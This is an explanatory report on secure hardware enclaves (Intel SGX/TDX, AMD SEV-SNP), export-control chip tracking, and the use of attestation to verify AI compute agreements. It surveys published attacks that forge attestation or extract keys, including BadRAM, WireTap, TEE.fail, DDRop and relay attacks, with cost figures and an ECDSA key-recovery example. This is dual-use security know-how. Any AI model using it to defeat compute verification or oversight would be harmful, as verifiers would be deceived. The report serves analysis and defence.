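There is no public evidence that any maker has knowingly certified a false device, but makers routinely use their other powers. In 2014, for example, Intel found an error in TSX, a feature of its Haswell processors meant to speed up some programs, and issued an update that switched the feature off on chips people already owned. The repair was reasonable, but it shows that a maker can remove a function years after designing it.

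A patch rating can mislead. Chuang and colleagues copied a signing key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", which means only that it had all of Intel's patches. Intel told them that no update could repair the underlying weakness in current processors. Revocation can be delayed because, as Sakurai notes, someone must first report a compromised machine to the maker, which may then take time to act. A maker might also hesitate to revoke thousands of processors that belong to one of its largest customers, though this is a guess about incentives and no one has documented it happening.

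Intel used to have a sixth power. On the first SGX processors, released in 2015, an enclave could run with full protection only if Intel had approved whoever signed its code. A program called the launch enclave enforced this rule, and developers needed a commercial agreement with Intel to get approval. Those without it could use only a debugging mode, which lets the machine's operator read the enclave's memory. Intel could have kept the regulator's checking program out of use by declining to approve its signer. Later processors have flexible launch control, which lets the machine's owner choose the key that approves enclaves. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, disliked the earlier arrangement, and the SGX support they released in 2021 works only where the owner has this choice.

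Intel's original attestation service also involved Intel in every check. A verifier had to send each report to Intel's server and wait for a signed verdict, so Intel could see who was asking and how often, and a fault at Intel could stop everyone's attestations. A newer method, available since 2018, lets verifiers download Intel's certificates and check reports themselves. Intel closed the old service on 2 April 2025.

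Intel gave plenty of notice, and the replacement leaves users less dependent on Intel from day to day. But everyone who still used the old service had to change their software, and processors without flexible launch control could not use the new method at all. Intel had also dropped SGX from its new consumer processors by then. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs needed SGX to play on a PC, so people who bought a newer computer could not play their existing discs on it. Sakurai points out that the discontinued consumer version was also better protected against attacks on memory than the server version that survives. Anyone designing a governance scheme to last twenty years should expect the hardware supplier to make several decisions like these, for commercial reasons unrelated to the scheme.

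### China's questions about the H20

A government can try to use a chip maker's powers for itself, and other governments may suspect that it has. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market within US export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

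Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia said its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and explained why it thought both were a bad idea. In its statement, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

Some of the regulator's claims have a basis. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill that would make regulators require tracking and would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia's GPUs can already prove their identity, and Transformer describes a successful demonstration of location checking on the H100, a chip of the same generation as the H20. Nvidia has also restricted what customers can do with its products. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected that they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency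 Ethereum, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model. Nvidia had announced that restriction before the sale, and it worked without anyone sending the card a command.

Nobody has shown that the H20 contains a hidden function that lets Nvidia or the US government disable it or read its data. China was also trying to rely less on foreign chips, which gave its officials a reason to discourage purchases whatever the H20 contained. On the public evidence, Nvidia's denial is more likely to be true than the accusation. But customers have no good way to check the denial, because they can't read all of the firmware, and even if it is true now, it may not be true of the next firmware version.

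### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster and the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced with others in May 2025, is meant to detect whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere forbidden, above all in China. It does not include Foster's idea of stopping chips from starting up.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. A House committee had approved it by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The final text was still to come. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has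 Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an AI safety campaigner estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose inspections, regular declarations by a reliable company that it still has its chips, signal-based location checks, or another method that works. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

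The location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs an answer with its own key, and the server measures the time t between the two. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometres, with t in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed one up. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who copied it could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. Someone also has to run the servers honestly.

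The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area) or new hardware for location checks. It applies only to chips that are made for data centres and located outside the United States. It also excludes central processors, so it would not affect the attestation chains that Intel and AMD run for theirs.

These exclusions are weaker than they may sound. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June text states only that nothing in it may "be construed to direct" the department to require such features, and it leaves the department's other export powers unchanged. It also requires a study, within two years, of ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips. These provisions don't create a kill switch,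 but they don't give foreign buyers a legal guarantee against one either.

Supporters of the bill point to chip smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months, and in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing its chips were being smuggled there. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the bill would make existing export controls more effective. The bill need not be expensive to carry out. One estimate quoted by Transformer is 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

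The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The supporters have better evidence on feasibility. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia went further in public on 30 November. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from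 signal delays.

The opponents' other argument, about trust, is harder to dismiss. They fear that foreign customers will see any tracked chip as an instrument of the US government and buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei instead. A location check doesn't expose the data on a chip and is very different from a kill switch. But the Chinese regulator cited these proposals when it summoned Nvidia, so at least one government was willing to treat location checks and kill switches as the same thing.

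Others think the bill asks for too little. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would let a company move chips before the inspectors arrive. The location check is also optional. If the department accepts declarations instead, the scheme will depend on the honesty of the companies that sign them and little on cryptography.

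### The US government as a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. There is no public evidence that it has used the shares to influence attestation, and the terms give it no obvious way to do so. However, a company may find it harder to refuse a request from such a large shareholder.

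American law matters more than who owns the shares, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and American courts, export officials and security agencies can make demands of any of them. Nvidia and Intel also have a financial link, since Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares. A foreign regulator that splits a key between Intel and AMD enclaves protects itself against a mistake or a leak at one of the makers, but it should count the two as one party if it is worried about the US government.

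## How secure enclaves have been broken, 2018 to 2026

An honest chip maker can still sell a processor that leaks secrets. Since 2018, researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, made AMD processors sign false reports, and read data that both designs should have hidden from the machine's operator. Some of these attacks need only software on the machine, while others require someone to open the case for a few minutes. The makers mostly decline to fix the latter.

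### Leaks through the processor

An enclave's data is encrypted in main memory, but the processor must decrypt it to use it. The processor keeps recently used data unencrypted in the cache, a small, fast store on the chip.

Foreshadow, published in August 2018, exploited the way processors run instructions ahead of time. When a program tried to read data it wasn't allowed to, Intel's chips of the time blocked the read but briefly kept computing with whatever the cache held at that address. They then discarded the results, but the computation had made some memory locations faster to read than others, and an attacker could work out the protected value by timing them. The researchers used this to read SGX enclaves, including the Intel enclave that holds the attestation key.

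A forger with a key stolen from one old laptop could pass for any genuine SGX machine, because Intel had made attestation signatures anonymous to protect users' privacy and nobody could tell which machine had signed a report. Intel issued new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and gave patched machines new keys so that verifiers could distinguish them from unpatched ones.

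SGAxe followed in 2020. Software could read data left in the small buffers that data passes through when it leaves the cache. The researchers used this to obtain attestation keys from machines that Intel's attestation service still accepted as fully patched. Intel responded with more microcode updates and changed the keys again. ÆPIC Leak, published in August 2022, did not rely on timing. Anyone with administrator rights could read leftover data, sometimes from an enclave, through the part of the processor that handles interrupts.

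Patches help only if people install them and verifiers require them. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of SGX attacks, found that computer makers took almost two months after disclosure to release updates for six common flaws. The researchers also tested PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect the keys to Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted unpatched machines because few people will update their firmware to watch a film. The researchers therefore used the Foreshadow attack, years after Intel had patched the flaw behind it, to extract an attestation key from an old processor, and CyberLink's server gave the disc keys to a fake enclave.

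Intel doesn't take responsibility for fixing every leak. Researchers inferred secrets from a TDX virtual machine by observing which memory it used and when. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that programs inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines, for instance by never letting a secret determine which address they read. That is reasonable advice for a short checking program, but hard to follow for an entire operating system.

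### Control of the host's software

Whoever runs a server controls its hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, and usually its UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect a virtual machine even if an attacker controls both. In 2026, researchers published several ways to bypass this protection.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacked the stack, the area of memory where a program records what to return to when it finishes a task. The stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack. AMD processors can run two programs on one core at once, and a hypervisor running on one half of the core could flip an undocumented setting that moved the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine on the other half. The virtual machine then read the wrong entries. This let the researchers recover a private RSA key, log in without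 the password, and gain full control of the victim's system in two ways.

AMD has released fixes. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on the next. For both scores, AMD assumed no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of a private key.

Two other attacks, Fabricked and BreakFAST, went through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. When the server starts, AMD's security processor, which also signs attestation reports, fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The hardware uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that hostile firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes, so that the table stayed partly blank while the processor reported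 a normal start. The hypervisor could then read and change a victim's memory, switch on a debugging mode that the virtual machine's owner had forbidden, and forge attestation reports.

*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, shows how a hypervisor can use the security processor to overwrite the chip's most sensitive settings, which the hypervisor can't change directly. The hypervisor can request operations such as moving a page of memory. The researchers made the page's address lead to one of those settings, and the security processor overwrote it. This let them disable the check that keeps attached devices out of protected memory. Their attacks enabled debugging and forged attestation on two generations of processor, took 1 to 25 milliseconds and never failed.

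The researchers reported both attacks to AMD in August and September 2025, and AMD sent server makers most of the fixes that November and December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked a severity of 5.9 and lists the minimum patch levels a verifier should demand. AMD (2026) rates the two flaws behind BreakFAST at 8.5 and 5.9. In September 2026, AMD removed the minimum patch levels from the BreakFAST bulletin without explanation, which leaves a remote verifier unsure which levels to demand.

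Infinity Fabric was not safe even then. *Mior*, another ETH Zurich attack, diverted the security processor's writes to a graphics card. The researchers believe that the processor reads the values back to check them, and that a card could return the values the processor expected. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless one. The team had to modify the server's firmware, but AMD tells users in its documents not to trust that firmware. They tested only one processor. AMD dated its first fix 12 August and planned to send server makers the rest in December.

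The same article describes Skyfall, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich and Google. If a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, although they made this easier by pausing the test machine at the right moment. *SKYFALL* adds that the attack can also expose AMD's decrypted microcode patches.

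Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior all get a genuine chip to sign a false report without extracting its signing key, so the signature doesn't reveal the forgery. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent, but gave up because the mechanism that checks its internal network is proprietary and undocumented. These attacks therefore don't show that Intel's equivalent is safer.

### The protection that servers gave up

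The first SGX processors protected their memory much more strongly than today's servers do. Besides encrypting data, they checked that nobody had altered it (integrity) and that it was the latest version (freshness).

If P is the data, a is its address and K is the secret key, the early processors stored something like

C = E_K(a, n, P),

where n is a counter that increases with every write. Because n changes, the same data looks different each time. Each block of memory also had a tag, a short code computed with a secret key, which no longer matched if someone changed the block. An attacker could still have restored an old block together with its old counter and tag. To prevent this, further tags covered the counters, and others covered those, up to a final value that never left the chip.

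These checks take up memory and time. They store an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data, which adds a quarter to the memory needed, and reading one block can mean checking several layers of tags. Intel could accept this overhead because the early processors encrypted at most 256 megabytes, a figure that a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). On a server with 1,000 gigabytes of protected memory, the counters and tags would fill another 250 gigabytes. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that server encryption also has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second.

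Intel and AMD therefore dropped the counter for their server enclaves, which leaves

C = E_K(a, P).

The same data at the same address now always encrypts to the same ciphertext. The processor can't distinguish current data from an old copy, and it normally has no integrity tag to check. TDX has an optional mode that adds tags, but even with them the processor can't detect an old copy.

Without a counter, someone who can see the traffic between the processor and its memory can learn to match encrypted values to their contents. If an enclave keeps writing a number from 0 to 15 at one address, only sixteen encrypted values can appear there. An observer who has learned which number each one stands for can read every later number written there without the key.

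Someone who can interfere with the traffic can also make the processor use old data. Suppose the solvent company's enclave keeps a running total for each buyer, and one buyer has taken 300 kilograms. A sale of another 250 should raise the total to 550, over the limit of 500. If the new total never reaches memory, the enclave reads the old 300, which still decrypts correctly, and reports that the buyer is within the limit.

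Server enclaves instead rely on rules about which software may access which memory, such as AMD's table of memory owners. These rules do not protect the wires outside the chip.

### A few minutes with the machine

The cheapest physical attack was BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024. Every memory module has a small chip that stores its size. BadRAM altered this information so that the module seemed larger than it was, according to an advisory from the server maker MiTAC Computing. The processor then had two addresses for the same physical memory, and an attacker could use the unprotected address to change data at the protected one. The researchers forged SEV-SNP attestations with about $10 of equipment. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts, as Intel's server enclaves already did.

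Battering RAM (2025) defeated these start-up checks with an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and its memory. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally while the server starts, then begins to redirect protected addresses. KU Leuven, where some of them work, says it costs under 50 euros. The researchers could read and change the memory of SGX enclaves on Intel servers, and they forged attestations on AMD servers. The device works only with DDR4, the older of the two kinds of memory in common use.

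WireTap, published at about the same time, only records signals. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs about $1,000, including a second-hand instrument for recording them. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes.

They could do this because the signature method, ECDSA, has a well-known weak point. Each signature uses a random number k that must stay secret. If h is the hash of the message, d the signing key and n a public prime, the signature consists of a number r, calculated from k, and

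s = (h + r·d) / k modulo n.

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the signing key, d = (s·k − h) / r. For example, let n = 11, d = 4, k = 3, h = 6 and r = 5. Then s = 26/3, which is 5 modulo 11. Someone who knows k can calculate d = (5 × 3 − 6)/5 = 9/5, which is 4 modulo 11. While the processor calculates a signature, it writes values that depend on small parts of k to memory, and an attacker can use a dictionary of encrypted values to recover those parts.

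TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers, for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Chuang and colleagues used this attack to forge the TDX report that let them borrow another computer's Nvidia GPU attestation. They also extracted keys from AMD virtual machines with ciphertext hiding turned on. That option stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the same data from the wires. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

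DDR5 memory seemed at first to resist devices that alter traffic, because its new command format blocks the redirection that Battering RAM uses. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that instead makes the memory discard a write and stops the error message from reaching the processor. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never needs to read the data. The parts cost $159 per device when bought for a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. Installing the device takes only a few minutes, and the attack then runs entirely in software.

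On TDX, the trusted firmware writes blank entries when it sets up the tables that control memory access. DDRop drops those writes, leaving entries chosen by the attacker that give the attacker's virtual machine access to any physical address. In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this access to switch a victim into debugging mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt. They then copied its memory in readable form and restored everything without being detected. They could also give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted program, which the TDX firmware then reported as genuine.

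Intel's optional mode with tags prevents the attack on other people's machines but not the forged measurement. The forgery matters more to a regulator, because a company that wants to cheat would run its own program and pass it off as the approved one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. DDRop also interferes with SEV-SNP, but the researchers report forged attestations only for TDX.

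### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks on memory from the published threat models for their server enclaves. A threat model is a statement of what a product should and should not resist. Intel replied to Chuang and colleagues that their work did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation and cites a table in AMD's technical paper that lists the exclusion.

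The researchers reply that makers sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list as possible attackers technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who tamper with memory modules during delivery, and authorities that compel a provider to give them access. SecurityWeek reports a similar list from the Battering RAM researchers, who told both makers about the attack in February 2025, months before publishing it. Schneier agrees, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

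The exclusion removes much of the protection that many customers think they are buying, although the makers are right that they disclosed it and that restoring freshness would require new hardware and slow it down. The exclusion matters even more for the solvent scheme, because the company under suspicion owns the server and has unlimited time to open it and work on the hardware.

AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks that it places outside its threat model. It fixed BadRAM, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for another such attack. The company seems more willing to fix physical attacks when new firmware is enough than when the remedy is a new chip.

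### Connections to the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail without any flaw in the chip. A client sending data to an enclave usually combines attestation with TLS encryption. This combination, called attested TLS, lets the client verify that the right software is running on genuine hardware, but not that it has connected to the specific machine it intended to reach.

A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the attacker silently diverts the connection, so the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The problem affects Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and the system Meta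 uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on such protocols.

Physical attacks are more useful if the attacker can redirect a data centre's traffic to a compromised machine somewhere else. Guards and cameras at the data centre are then much less reassuring.

### The attacks compared

Where the second column mentions physical access, the attacker generally needs control of the server's software as well.

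| Attack | Access needed | Product | What researchers obtained | Cost or success rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software on the machine | Intel SGX | Enclave data and an attestation key | Software only | Microcode and new keys |
| SGAxe (2020) | Software on the machine | Intel SGX | Attestation keys from patched machines | Software only | Microcode and new keys |
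| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Administrator rights | Intel SGX | Enclave data and keys | Software only | Microcode and new keys |
| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host | Intel TDX | Secrets inferred from memory use | Software only | Left to programs inside the enclave |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | A private key, logins, full control of the victim | Moves the pointer reliably | Fixes; rated 3.2 or 4.6 |
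| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and UEFI | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory access, forged attestation | Software only | Fixes; rated 5.9 |
| BreakFAST (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory access, forged attestation | 100% in 1–25 milliseconds | Fixes; rated 8.5 and 5.9 |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, UEFI and an attached device | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory access, forged attestation | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | Fixes from August to December 2026 |
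| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | A disk-encryption key | Software only | Fixes from August to November 2026 |
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical, brief | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | About $10 | Start-up check in firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, brief | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | SGX memory, forged AMD attestation | Under $50 | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Attestation key | About $1,000; 45 minutes | Out of scope |
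| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, other keys from AMD machines | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (2026) | Physical, brief | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | TDX memory, forged TDX attestation | $159 in parts | Physical attacks remain out of scope |
| Relay attacks (2026) | Ability to divert a connection to a compromised machine | Attested TLS | Data meant for another server | None of seven defences worked | Formal verification of new standards |

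### Secret Network's master key

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps transactions private. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, it was the first public blockchain to run private programs in enclaves. Every computer in the network, called a node, has an SGX enclave that holds a copy of the same master key, the consensus seed. Users encrypt their transactions so that only the enclaves can read them. An enclave decrypts each transaction, updates the encrypted records and publishes the result. Anyone could join by running a node that passed attestation, and its enclave then received the seed.

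Secrecy therefore depended on every enclave. One person with one vulnerable computer was enough to break that secrecy, and each new node gave attackers another chance.

*How Stuff Gets eXposed* showed in 2022 that such a person could extract the seed with an inexpensive PC whose processor was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. The researchers bought one, joined the network by following the public instructions, and extracted the seed from their own machine. To prove it, they signed a message with a key derived from the seed. They then destroyed their copy of the main network's keys and set up a public demonstration that decrypted transactions on a test network.

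Anyone with the seed could decrypt every private transaction on the main network since it began. The encrypted transactions are on a public blockchain, so nobody can remove them. People's money was generally safe because the seed did not let its holder forge transactions. The network's documentation had promised that a break in SGX would compromise users' privacy but not the system's integrity. It had also described such breaks as theoretical or as needing a laboratory.

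Intel had known about the flaw since 5 December 2021, and its discoverers published it on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to let unpatched machines keep passing attestation until 7 March 2023, to give manufacturers time to distribute the update. The researchers confirmed on 1 October that the flaw affected Secret Network and alerted its developers, who stopped all new registrations on 4 October by revoking their own credential with Intel's attestation service. In November they readmitted processor types without the flaw. Intel brought its March deadline forward to 29 November, though many popular machines would not get the update until January.

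The most dangerous period was the eight weeks between publication and the freeze. An attacker only had to join the network during that time, which took no expertise. Extracting the seed was harder, but the attacker could do it offline, even years later. Some honest operators may have run vulnerable nodes without knowing it, and could still decide to extract the seed from their own disks.

Nobody can find out whether anyone extracted the seed, because doing so leaves no trace on the network. Secret's developers estimated that 4 per cent of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could also have used an existing node to prepare a vulnerable machine without leaving any record on the blockchain. The researchers could only advise users to assume that their past transactions might become public.

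Secret's developers began work on a way to replace the seed and protect later transactions. In 2025 the WireTap paper named Secret Network among the blockchains whose private transactions its attack could expose. The 2022 repairs kept out machines with a known flaw, but WireTap also works on fully patched servers. An attacker who copies such a server's attestation key can present a fake enclave as genuine. If the network accepts the fake enclave and sends it the new seed, replacing the old one will not have protected later transactions.

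## Deciding when to rely on secure hardware

The risk that attacks on secure enclaves pose to a scheme depends on who can open the machine and what that person would gain by cheating, so the same server can be a sensible choice for one scheme but reckless for another.

### Who can open the machine

A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud firm relies on people who could attack the server but have little reason to. They would have to get equipment past guards, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results without being reported by a colleague. The firm would gain little from one hospital's records and could lose much of its business if customers found out. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on this assumption, which seems right for ordinary commercial data. It is less convincing if the cloud firm competes with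 its customer, or if a government can secretly order the firm to help.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. Glaze sees the technology's purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive". An enclave in a well-guarded building can still serve that purpose, even if it can't shut the host out completely.

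An anonymous operator who runs a blockchain node in a spare room can tamper with the machine for months, has no reputation to lose, and may gain a lot if the network handles money. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the WireTap researchers advised networks not to admit arbitrary operators. Every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already screened its operators or began to. A network that anyone can join shouldn't rely on enclaves to protect a valuable secret.

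Secure hardware is hardest to rely on when a state or an AI developer owns the machines being verified. Suppose two countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and each wants evidence from the other's data centres. Each country employs the guards at its own data centres and can open any machine there at any time. The advantage from cheating could be worth far more than the cost of an attack. No victim of a data leak will complain either, because the attack harms only the verifier, who sees a valid signature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that makers designed the security features of current AI chips for clouds with many customers, not for owners who attack their own hardware. The solvent company with an enclave on its own server presents the same problem on a smaller scale.

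### One secret on fifty machines

Physical access affects how likely each machine is to fail, but the design determines how much a failure costs. If n machines hold the same master key, and each independently has a probability p of falling to an attacker within a year, the chance that the key leaks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 50 machines hold the same key and each has an independent 1 per cent risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, no more than five such machines could hold the key.

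The table compares this arrangement with four others. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every machine for the whole year.

| Arrangement | Chance of any leak | Average share of the year's data exposed | Average share with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key on all 50 machines | 39.5% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| A new shared key every month | 39.5% | 4.1% | 8.9% |
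| A separate key for each machine | 39.5% | 1% | 6.0% |
| One key split between 25 Intel and 25 AMD machines | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 25 Intel–AMD pairs, each with its own split key | 0.25% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Separate keys limit each break-in to a fiftieth of the data, but they don't make break-ins less likely. They work only if no machine has to read all the data, whereas every enclave on Secret Network had to.

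The figure for monthly keys assumes that the attacker copies one key and then loses access, which wouldn't happen if the network still accepted the attacker's fake enclave. The figure also assumes that the machines delete old keys and don't calculate new ones from them.

In the split arrangements, an attacker needs one half of the key from an Intel machine and the other from an AMD machine. For a single split key, the chance of that is (1 − 0.99²⁵)², or 4.9 per cent. Any chance of a shared flaw reduces this gain, and a 36 per cent chance would make the split key as exposed as the single key was without such a flaw. That figure is plausible for an attacker with physical access, since Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all worked to some extent against both makers. Splitting a key between makers protects mainly against a software flaw or a leaked key at one of them. The two machines also need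 different operators, because one technician with an interposer could otherwise attack both.

Running a calculation on more than one enclave makes a false answer less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose an Intel machine and an AMD machine each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, and the verifier accepts only matching answers. A false answer then needs both machines to fail, which has a 0.01 per cent chance. But both machines hold the data, so the chance of a leak nearly doubles, to 1.99 per cent. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, point out the same trade-off for audits of AI models. A designer should therefore decide whether an enclave is meant to protect secrecy or correctness before deciding how many to use.

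### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report doesn't reveal where the machine is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) uses the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that the hardware belongs to a known data-centre operator. All the methods below also require trusting that operator, or whoever vouches for it.

The simplest method is a public list, such as Google's registry, where anyone can check whether the unique number in an Intel machine's certificate belongs to one of Google's TDX hosts. The check takes a single web request, and Flashbots, which builds trading infrastructure for Ethereum, has added it to its verification software. Before the registry existed, the Ritual engineer complained that anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that appeared to come from Google. The registry fixes this problem, but only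 for Google's machines.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets any owner of Intel servers vouch for them. Flashbots' post *Mind the Gap* describes how it works. The owner records the permanent numbers of its processors. When a server first starts, it creates a second, resettable number, and a document signed by Intel links the two. The owner then signs a statement that the resettable number belongs to its fleet, and verifiers look for that number in the attestation. An owner who sells the server can reset the number, which makes the old statement useless. According to Sakurai, Intel was shipping the mechanism with its attestation software by September 2026, but only for SGX and TDX.

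Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same using ordinary certificates. It works on Intel and AMD machines and, for an Arm design, in an emulator. A bank, for example, could certify its own servers and withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The check also stops someone who has copied an attestation key from a machine at home, because the maker's certificate ties that key to a chip the bank never certified. It doesn't protect against someone who can get access to the bank's own servers.

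Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design by Rezabek and colleagues, also checks the software underneath the virtual machine. It uses a TPM, a separate security chip found in most servers:

1. As the server starts, the TPM records fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor.
2. The server locks a signing key to those fingerprints, so the key works only while the approved software is running. A certificate from the cloud firm identifies the TPM as one of its own.
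3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a fresh number, receives one report from the processor and another signed with the locked key, and checks that they belong together.

Rezabek and colleagues built DCEA on a Google Cloud server with TDX and proved that it stops an attacker who runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM's part of the check to an honest cloud server. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail lets people forge it on machines they own, so a verifier would be wise to look up the chip's number as well. DCEA is also slower than checking a list, taking about 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report, and AMD's processors lack some of the measurements it needs.

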